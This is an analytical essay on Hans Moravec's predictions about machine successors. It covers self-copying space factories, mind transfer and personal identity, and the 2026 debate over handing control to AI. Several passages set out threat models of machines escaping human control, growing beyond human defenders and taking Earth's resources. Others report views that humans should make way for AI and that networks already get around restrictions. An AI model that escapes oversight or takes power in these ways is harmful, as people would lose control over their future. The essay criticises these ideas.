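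He expected the big expansion to come from factories in the asteroids that could make more factories. Solar-powered robots would dig up raw material and deliver it to automatic plants, which would turn it into metal, plastic and electronic parts. Other robots would assemble these into more robots and more plants. The number of factories would grow exponentially as long as they reproduced faster than they wore out. The owner could become very rich by selling a small part of the output.

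A simple example shows what Moravec meant by "parasitic drag". Suppose that each year, every factory makes enough parts to build half of another factory, and a fifth of all factories wear out. The table shows how long the number of factories takes to double if some of the output goes to other uses.

| Use of the output | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All of it for new factories | 30% | 2.6 years |
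| A tenth for sale | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Half for keeping people alive | 5% | 14.2 years |

The last row assumes that the people contribute nothing. If they repaired enough factories or improved enough designs to offset the resources needed to support them, they would not be a burden. This is why Moravec expected the first societies in space to be partnerships, with people becoming a burden only as the machines improved. But he thought automation would become very attractive in space even before machines were as capable as people.

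People have not settled in space as Moravec expected. He thought humanity would expand there "in the near future", partly in habitats of the kind Gerard O'Neill had proposed. O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, wanted to build huge rotating cylinders with soil and weather inside. In 1974 he gave 1988 as the earliest date for the first, which would house 10,000 people. Moravec gave the same year for human-equivalent hardware. In 2026 about ten people at a time lived in orbit, in small stations that depended on supplies from Earth, and nobody had landed on the Moon since 1972.

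Machines have visited every planet in the solar system, and more than ten thousand working satellites orbit the Earth. Two rovers are still exploring Mars, one of them after fourteen years. Moravec was right that machines would do most of the work in space, and they did so long before they were anywhere near as clever as people, because a rover needs far less help from Earth than an astronaut does.

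Moravec's self-copying asteroid factories do not exist either. No one has mined an asteroid for profit. In 2023 the American probe OSIRIS-REx brought back about 120 grams of rock from one after a seven-year mission. Even on Earth, nobody has built a factory that can completely copy itself from raw materials. Making chips alone requires thousands of specialised suppliers, and a factory in the asteroids would have to replace them all or import the parts. Moravec gave no date for the factories and expected machines of human ability to speed up their growth, so their absence does not refute him, but it does suggest that he underestimated how much industry is needed before a factory can first copy itself.

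### Whether the fastest-growing society wins

Moravec thought competition would keep people from refusing to build such machines. If the United States unilaterally stopped developing technology, he argued, it would soon fall to the Soviet military or lose out to its trading partners, and the ideals that led it to stop would then have no more influence than those of a small religious cult. His argument therefore required only a few societies to want intelligent machines, because those societies would outgrow the rest.

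This competition resembles natural selection, but a society, unlike an animal, can adopt what makes its rivals successful. It can copy their inventions without copying how they treat their people. Japan industrialised quickly after 1868 by borrowing foreign technology, without becoming a copy of the countries it borrowed from. A country could use the same machines as its competitors and still pay its citizens a dividend. Competition would then favour using the machines, but not any particular treatment of people.

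The argument also depends on what is growing. The countries with the fastest-growing populations today are mostly among the poorest, and they do not dominate others. Moravec could answer that he meant growth in what a society can do, and that additional machines would add more to this than additional poor people. That is reasonable, but it means that the size of a machine population does not show how powerful its society is.

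Competition works more strongly against people the larger the share of output they receive. Suppose two communities of machines start at the same size, reinvest everything they produce and grow by 20% a year. If one of them instead gives 1% of its output to people, its growth falls to 19.8%. After 53 years it is about 8% smaller than the other, which is not a decisive disadvantage. If it gives people half of its output, it grows by only 10% a year and is about a hundredth of the other's size after the same period. A community could therefore support its people and remain competitive if they were content with a small share of a very large output.

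Even the community that grows by 10% becomes 156 times as large as it was. Its share of the total shrinks, but it keeps everything it had, and its people could be much richer than before. Falling behind becomes dangerous when the larger community wants what the smaller one has and can take it. European settlers displaced the native peoples of the Americas by taking their land and bringing diseases that killed most of them, not just by growing faster somewhere else.

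Societies can also agree to limit how they compete. In 1987 governments began to sign the Montreal Protocol, a treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These chemicals were cheap and useful, so a country that kept making them might have gained an advantage, but eventually every member of the United Nations joined. However, industry had affordable substitutes, and a country that gave up machine labour would lose far more. Moravec thought it would take an "evil and unlikely miracle" for the whole human race to turn away from progress. An agreement on what machines may own, or on how much of their output belongs to people, would require much less than turning away from progress.

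No society has yet had the choice Moravec described, because all of them, even the most heavily automated, have needed people to grow. His forecast about competition can't be tested until some community can expand without people and others choose not to.

### From a vanishing share to extinction

In the 1978 essays, machines leave people behind by spreading into space, which does not require anyone on Earth to die. The nature preserve in Moravec's 1991 essay follows naturally from this idea. He wrote there that "meek humans would inherit the earth" while machines expanded into the rest of the universe.

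By 1995 Moravec was less sure that the machines would stay away. In Platt's account of their conversation, companies run by robots move some of their work into space, where energy and minerals are plentiful and no one regulates pollution or safety. A small group of robots is enough to start, since they can build everything else there, including copies of themselves. This is harmless as long as the parent companies obey the law and people write it. But when one of the companies goes out of business, no one is left to supervise its research division in space. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These machines would evolve by competing with one another and soon use up all the material and sunlight within reach.

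People now use about 20 trillion watts of power. Suppose machines began with 1% of that and their use grew by 20% a year. After about 75 years they would need as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth provides, and after about 190 years they would need the sun's entire output. Long before that, any material or sunlight that still belonged to people would be valuable to the machines.

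Elsewhere in the interview, which Elon University reproduces, Moravec described the machines expanding back towards the Earth as a glowing region of space, with activity too small for a person to see. They would transform matter itself, and he did not think humanity would last long under those conditions. The 1978 argument lacked this step, in which the machines take the resources that people live on.

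It also adds several assumptions that the original argument did not need. The machines have to escape human control and avoid being recaptured or destroyed while they are still few. They have to keep growing until they run short of room elsewhere. The machines that still obey people have to be too weak to defend the Earth, even though they have a whole planet's resources and may be just as intelligent. Moravec's plan for lawful companies to suppress rogue ones by force might also work against the wildlife if someone noticed it early enough. Otherwise, the machines in space could outgrow the defenders within a few decades, for the same reason that people's share fell below 1% in the example.

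## Machine heirs and the transfer of minds

In his 1978 essay, Moravec wrote that the displacement of humans by machines "may not be as bad as it sounds" and gave three reasons. Everyone dies anyway and lives on only through children and culture, a more capable successor would be better at surviving disasters, and the machines could store human minds and genes and bring people back. For readers who wanted to survive in person, he described an operation that would move a mind into a computer.

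### Three reasons not to mind

Moravec argued that all individuals are already biologically bound to die, so people can hope for immortality only in their children and their culture. He suggested that they should be happy to see that culture become as capable as possible.

People care about what outlives them. Parents save for grandchildren they may never meet, and scientists work on problems they don't expect to see solved. But an earlier death is still a harm, even though everyone dies. If machines took the land that fed a 30-year-old, she would lose perhaps fifty years of life, and a thriving machine culture would not give them back. The argument is strongest if displacement is slow enough that everyone alive lives out a normal life while fewer and fewer children are born. Even then, people who wanted children and could not have them would lose something important.

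A culture also needs someone to value it, and a machine could store every recording of Mozart without enjoying any of them. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, his *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children*, Leithauser (1989) doubted that human art would mean much to immortal beings, even ones who could enjoy things. He thought people can understand *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* centuries later because they are as helpless before death as the people who wrote them.

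Moravec's argument from disasters has a similar gap. He listed disasters that could strike, including a deadly virus, an asteroid, an exploding sun and an alien invasion, and said that trying to hold back the growth of culture was an almost certain way to commit suicide in the long term. But if a virus killed everyone and the machines carried on, the culture would survive without the people. Machines could protect people from such disasters without replacing them. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, using machines far less clever than people.

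The sun will not explode, but it will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Moravec is right that a civilisation needs far greater abilities than ours over such periods, but this is no reason to hurry. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance that a natural disaster will destroy humanity or its long-term prospects within a century at about 1 in 10,000, and the chance that AI will do so at about 1 in 10. On these figures, waiting a century would add about 0.01 percentage points of natural risk, so it would be worthwhile if the extra care lowered the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9%. Ord's figures are rough guesses, but his estimate for AI would have to be a thousand times too high for the two risks to be equal. Moravec has a better case with disasters that people cause, such as an engineered virus, since better technology might help stop one, though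 it might also help someone make one.

The promise to bring people back depends on what the machines store. A human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. By Moravec's later estimate, a brain holds 100 million megabytes, about 130,000 times as much. Genes would therefore take little storage, but they would produce babies, whom the machines would have to raise and teach to speak. To bring back an adult who had died, the machines would need a record of that person's mind, so the promise relies on mind transfer.

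The machines would also have to want to bring people back to life. Moravec thought they should keep the information for their own benefit, but they could use it without reviving anyone, just as researchers learn from the skins of extinct birds in museums.

By about 1993 Moravec had extended the idea of mind transfer to whole worlds. A passage from a planned book, printed in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, describes an expanding region of pure computing that memorises everything it consumes. Living things inside it continue as simulations and notice nothing. Anyone who accepts this as survival has little reason to object when machines dismantle the Earth, so an idea that Moravec had offered to comfort people displaced by machines now served to excuse the displacement.

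### The operation

Moravec proposed mind transfer for "the egomaniacs among us". He wrote that people fall behind machines because people evolve through genes and death, while machines evolve through science and technology. He considered genetic engineering but thought it would amount to building robots out of protein, which is stable only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure. He wanted instead to move the mind to a different material.

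The idea went back to his schooldays. Elon University reproduces an account of how another student told him that no machine could ever be truly human. Moravec suggested replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. The operation in the 1978 essay works in much the same way:

1. A surgeon, probably a machine, opens the patient's skull under local anaesthetic. The patient stays awake, lying next to a computer powerful enough to run a human mind.
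2. The surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons without damaging it and works out its structure and chemistry.
3. It writes a program that behaves as the clump does, and runs it on a small part of the computer. Fine wires carry the neurons' inputs to the program, so that the surgeon and the patient can check its accuracy.
4. The surgeon puts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain. By pressing a button, the patient can switch from the neurons to the program and back.
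5. Once the patient is satisfied that there is no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the clump.
6. The surgeon repeats this with neighbouring clumps until none are left, sometimes merging several programs into a more efficient one. It then replaces the patient's old senses and muscles with better ones.

Moravec's figure of 40 billion neurons works out to 400 million clumps. At one clump a second, day and night, the operation would take nearly 13 years. To finish in a day, the surgeon would have to replace about 4,600 clumps every second, far too many for the patient to test with a button, so the patient would have to trust the surgeon about nearly all of them. Each program might also differ from its clump by too little for anyone to feel, but 400 million such differences could add up to a different personality.

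According to Leithauser, *Mind Children* also describes two methods that don't require this surgery. In one, a tiny monitor records the signals passing through the corpus callosum, the nerve fibres that join the two halves of the brain. A computer uses them to build a model of the person's thinking, then starts adding its own signals and takes over functions as the brain ages. In the other, a person wears a recording device for years, and the recordings become the memory of a new mind. Both methods are gentler than copying the neurons surgically, but they collect much less information. The wearable device, for example, records only what happens around a person.

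### Life as a program

After the operation, Moravec's patient turns a control marked "speed" from slow to fast, to think a thousand times faster than before. A year's worth of thought would take less than nine hours. If a friend with a biological brain took a minute to answer a question, the wait would feel like almost 17 hours, so the two might soon stop talking.

Running this fast would require a thousand times the computing power needed to match a brain. At Moravec's long-run rate for electronics, that much power would take another fifteen years to become affordable. Merging the programs might reduce the power needed, but he did not say by how much.

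The patient's mind is now a program, so anyone with access to the machine can change or copy it. Moravec imagined a thousand copies of one person. If an accident destroyed the machine, a new one could load the latest copy from magnetic tape, and the person would lose only the memories formed since that copy was made. He thought death would mean almost nothing to someone who was copied often.

A program can also travel by radio. A signal reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds, but sending a whole mind would take more than nine days at a billion bits a second, using Moravec's later figure of 100 million megabytes (8 × 10¹⁴ bits). Apollo crews reached the Moon in about three days. Radio would be much faster over longer distances, since a spacecraft takes months to reach Mars and the transmission would take only minutes longer than one to the Moon.

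Moravec also expected people to learn to merge memories. A traveller and the copy who stayed at home could each remember both experiences, labelled by where they happened. Different people could then exchange selected memories, skills and attitudes. Nobody would have room for all the world's knowledge, and someone else would usually have a better version of any talent, so people would keep replacing their own abilities with other people's. He expected individuality to wear away until a "community mind" formed. Dolphins, elephants, whales and perhaps giant squid could join it, while simpler organisms might contribute only their DNA. This mind would spread outward from the solar system and perhaps merge with similar minds from elsewhere.

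People who undergo the operation to preserve themselves end up exchanging most of what made them different from everyone else. Moravec told Blair that it would be hard to draw strict boundaries between an individual and a community. The exchanges might all be voluntary, but someone who refused them would fall behind for the same reason that people without the operation had, so mind transfer would only postpone the displacement.

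### The original and the copy

Moravec himself raised the main difficulty. He suggested that the copy left on Earth could be shut down while the traveller was on the Moon, but said that if it kept running, there would be two versions of the person, with different memories of the trip.

The version on Earth and the version on the Moon cannot both be the person who existed before the trip. If they were, they would be the same person as each other, but one has spent the week on the Moon and the other has not, and either could die while the other lived. Shutting down the version on Earth does not remove the problem. If the version on the Moon is only a copy while the original runs, it is hard to see how switching off a machine 400,000 kilometres away could turn it into the original.

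In *Mind Children*, Moravec defended what he called the pattern-identity position, which holds that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, whatever material carries it. He pointed out that the body replaces its atoms over the years, yet the person remains. Leithauser quotes him as concluding that people inside a sufficiently detailed simulation would be as real as anyone outside.

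The replacement of atoms shows that a person does not need to keep the same matter to survive, but not that having the same pattern is enough. Burning one of a novel's thousands of copies does not destroy the novel, but someone who is afraid to die usually wants more than for a copy of themselves to exist somewhere.

The pattern-identity position also becomes harder to defend the longer both versions exist. They have different experiences from the first second, so their patterns soon differ. Shutting down the version on Earth after a minute might be like forgetting a minute, but doing so after twenty years, when it has new friends and perhaps a new marriage, looks like killing someone. Moravec's plan to merge the two sets of memories would preserve both versions' experiences, but only if both agreed to it.

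In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if one person divides into two, neither is strictly the same person as the original, but each has the connections of memory and character that make survival worth wanting. If Parfit is right, a traveller can look forward to the trip without knowing which version to call "me". Philosophers who think a person is a living human animal would reply that the traveller has no future on the Moon.

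### What gradual replacement settles

The operation seems to avoid this puzzle because the surgeon discards the old brain in pieces, leaving only one patient, who stays awake throughout. In the *Mind Children* version, replaced tissue keeps receiving and reacting to signals until the surgeon sucks it out, although its output no longer has any effect. If the surgeon left all the tissue in place until the end, the skull would then contain a complete working brain with no way to speak or move, and emptying it would look very much like killing the patient. Removing the brain a clump at a time spreads the same loss over the whole operation.

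Moravec's question from school does not settle the matter either. No single neuron makes the difference between a human being and a machine, but many together could, just as a man can go bald even though no single hair makes the difference.

The button is a good test of function, but it cannot show that consciousness has moved to the computer. If the program sends the same signals as the clump, the rest of the brain reacts the same way, and the patient reports that nothing has changed. The patient would say this whether or not the program had any experiences, because all the patient's words depend on those signals.

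The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1990) made a related objection in *Matter Over Mind*, his review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. He called the description of the operation "horrific". He thought volunteers might well fail to notice when a small part of the brain stopped working. As the surgeon removed more of the brain, less and less of the person would remain to notice anything, and awareness would fade away.

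Some medical evidence supports this. A few patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. Their doctors can tell that they are wrong, and Moravec's surgeon could likewise find out whether an ability had been lost, but nobody has a comparable test for awareness.

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if a perfect replacement made experience fade, the patient would at some stage have only faint experiences of colour or pain but still sincerely describe them as vivid. Such a person would be thinking clearly yet be completely wrong about their own experience. Chalmers found this implausible and concluded that the replacement would probably be conscious. Even if he is right, a conscious program might still be a new person, as the case of the Moon traveller shows.

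Penrose also complained that Moravec took one disputed view of the mind for granted. Penrose described three views, which have different consequences for the operation.

| View | Could a computer behave like the patient? | Would it be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and awareness are computation | Yes | Yes |
| A computer can simulate a brain, but simulation does not produce awareness (John Searle) | Yes | No |
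| The brain does something no present type of computer can do (Penrose) | No | No |

Penrose expected that computers would never achieve genuine understanding or insight, so language models that write programs and pass exams are some evidence against his view. Searle's view is unaffected, because it allows a computer to do everything a person does without feeling anything.

### Scanning brains by 2026

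Moravec's surgeon scans living neurons without harming them, but the detailed brain maps available by 2026 came from dead tissue that researchers had cut into very thin slices and photographed with electron microscopes. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The same year, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex. The tissue contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the data took up 1,400 terabytes.

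Moravec put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, which is 1.5 million times the volume of the imaged sample. Images of the whole brain at the same level of detail would fill about two billion terabytes, twenty million times his estimate of the brain's memory capacity. A finished program would not need most of this detail, but nobody yet knows which parts it could leave out.

A wiring map also does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. In 2025 the MICrONS project combined a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with recordings of tens of thousands of its neurons, made while the mouse watched videos. This comes closer to what the surgeon would need to know. But the Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades for emulating a human brain does not cover the surgeon's procedure, in which the patient is awake and is meant to survive.

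### Weizenbaum's charge

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose family had left Nazi Germany when he was a boy, attacked Moravec's vision on moral grounds. According to Elon University, he said *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. He accused Moravec of talking about the genocide of biological humanity during a debate in Germany, where the audience was on Weizenbaum's side. Infobae's account of an interview with Moravec says he replied that no species lasts forever, but Huxiu's account of the same interview says he only thought this at the time.

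Genocide requires an intention to destroy a people, and Moravec did not propose killing anyone. The charge of genocide fits the 1978 essay less well than it fits his later forecast of machines returning from space, a prospect that did not seem to trouble him much.

His reply is a poor defence in either case. Everyone dies eventually, but that does not excuse murder. The reply also gives little reason to expect humanity to end early, since mammal species typically last about a million years and ours is only about 300,000 years old.

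Moravec preferred to think of the change as one generation making way for the next. In *Mind Children*, people live for a while on the work of their machines. The machines then leave to seek their own fortunes, as children do, and people, like ageing parents, quietly fade away. In a passage that Elon University reproduces, he told *Wired* in 1995 that people live in cities full of strangers but still have Stone Age brains, and that they can build "robot children" better suited to these conditions. He added that the machines would remember us as their ancestors.

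Comparing machines to children makes displacement seem natural, but parents grow old whether or not they have children. Humanity does not age like this, because new people keep being born. It would fade only if something stopped people from being born or from living. Most parents also hope for grandchildren of their own kind. If a city doesn't suit people, that can be a reason to change the city.

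Penrose drew a bleaker conclusion from Searle's view. If computers can outdo people without being conscious, handing them the planet would leave it ruled by "insentient robots". Giving way to machines that are not conscious would be a far worse mistake than refusing to give way to machines that are. Refusing would lose the world some of the good lives that conscious machines might have had, but if people disappeared and the machines were not conscious, there might be nobody left for whom anything is good or bad.

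Moravec's answer, as he told Blair, was that a robot needs models of the people and other robots around it, and he thought such models would amount to something very close to human consciousness. If a robot saw another robot trying to make its owner happy, it would describe that robot as loving, and it could apply the same description to itself. This explains why a robot would say that it loves someone, but the patient with the button has already shown that the right words are not enough. Leithauser noticed a similar slip in the book. Moravec introduces "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks, as names for a robot's success and danger messages, then drops the marks and writes as if the robot felt them.

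### "Mind children" in 2026

Moravec's phrase "mind children" reappeared in Spinney (2026), *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, a *Guardian* article published on 31 May. It begins with a dinner party for AI workers in Silicon Valley. According to one guest, the host said theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could now upload their consciousness instead. Nobody can do this yet, and Moravec himself no longer wants to. Huxiu reports that he told an interviewer in 2026 that it sounded uncomfortable and rather painful, and that even in the 1990s he had not expected to live to see it.

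Others are more interested in machine heirs than in uploading human minds. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, said in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* that AI researchers often talk in private as if favouring people over AI were a kind of mental infection and people should get out of the way. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium about building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience there that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. The organiser, Dan Faggella, said it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

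The economist Robin Hanson makes the comparison with children more exact in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, where he argues that AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is anything that an earlier thing causes to exist and to resemble it, with or without DNA. By this definition, a novel is a descendant of its author, but a weak one because it depends on people to reproduce. AIs inherit human culture and may keep spreading for a very long time. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals and indulgent towards descendants, so Hanson thinks people should indulge AIs.

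A reader of Hanson's essay replied that people care about particular human beings and about humanity, and rarely about descendants as such. This seems right. If "descendants" is defined broadly enough to include novels, parents can hardly use the definition to decide whom to love. Hanson's own standard also counts against machines that displace people, because he thinks the descendants most worth indulging include those that do the least harm to other descendants, among them human children.

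Moravec now makes a more practical argument. Infobae reports that he told *New York* magazine people will have to make way for neural networks because the networks can already get around restrictions. When he wrote *Mind Children*, he expected programmers to decide every detail of the machines' motives. Huxiu reports that he thinks neural networks rule out that kind of control. But his picture of the machines as humanity's children depended on it. In 1978 he expected them to take along "everything we consider important", and there is much less reason to expect that if nobody can choose what they value.

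Those who reject succession often start from the same difficulty. In a lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, criticised what he calls *The Silent Consensus*, a rarely stated expectation in the AI industry that human primacy will end. In his example, competition pushes company owners to hand control to machines. He accepts that people might do very well under machines that valued them highly, but says they might also lose the ability to influence what happens to them.

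Critics have begun to call the plan to let AIs take charge "handoverism". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* collects several responses. The writer Ruxandra Teslo objects that the plan aims to reduce people's power to act, which earlier technology aimed to increase. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to require reports on how much of the relevant work AI companies have automated. The computer scientist Boaz Barak would keep people in control by having well-behaved AIs monitor the others. He thinks this will fail on the present course and would require a limit on the speed of progress, but he does not know how to set one.

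Mowshowitz finds every alternative to a handover he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent machines. He and Moravec agree that people probably could not control such machines. Moravec concludes that people must make way for them, but that follows only if someone is bound to build them. In 1978, Moravec thought competition between societies would ensure that someone did.
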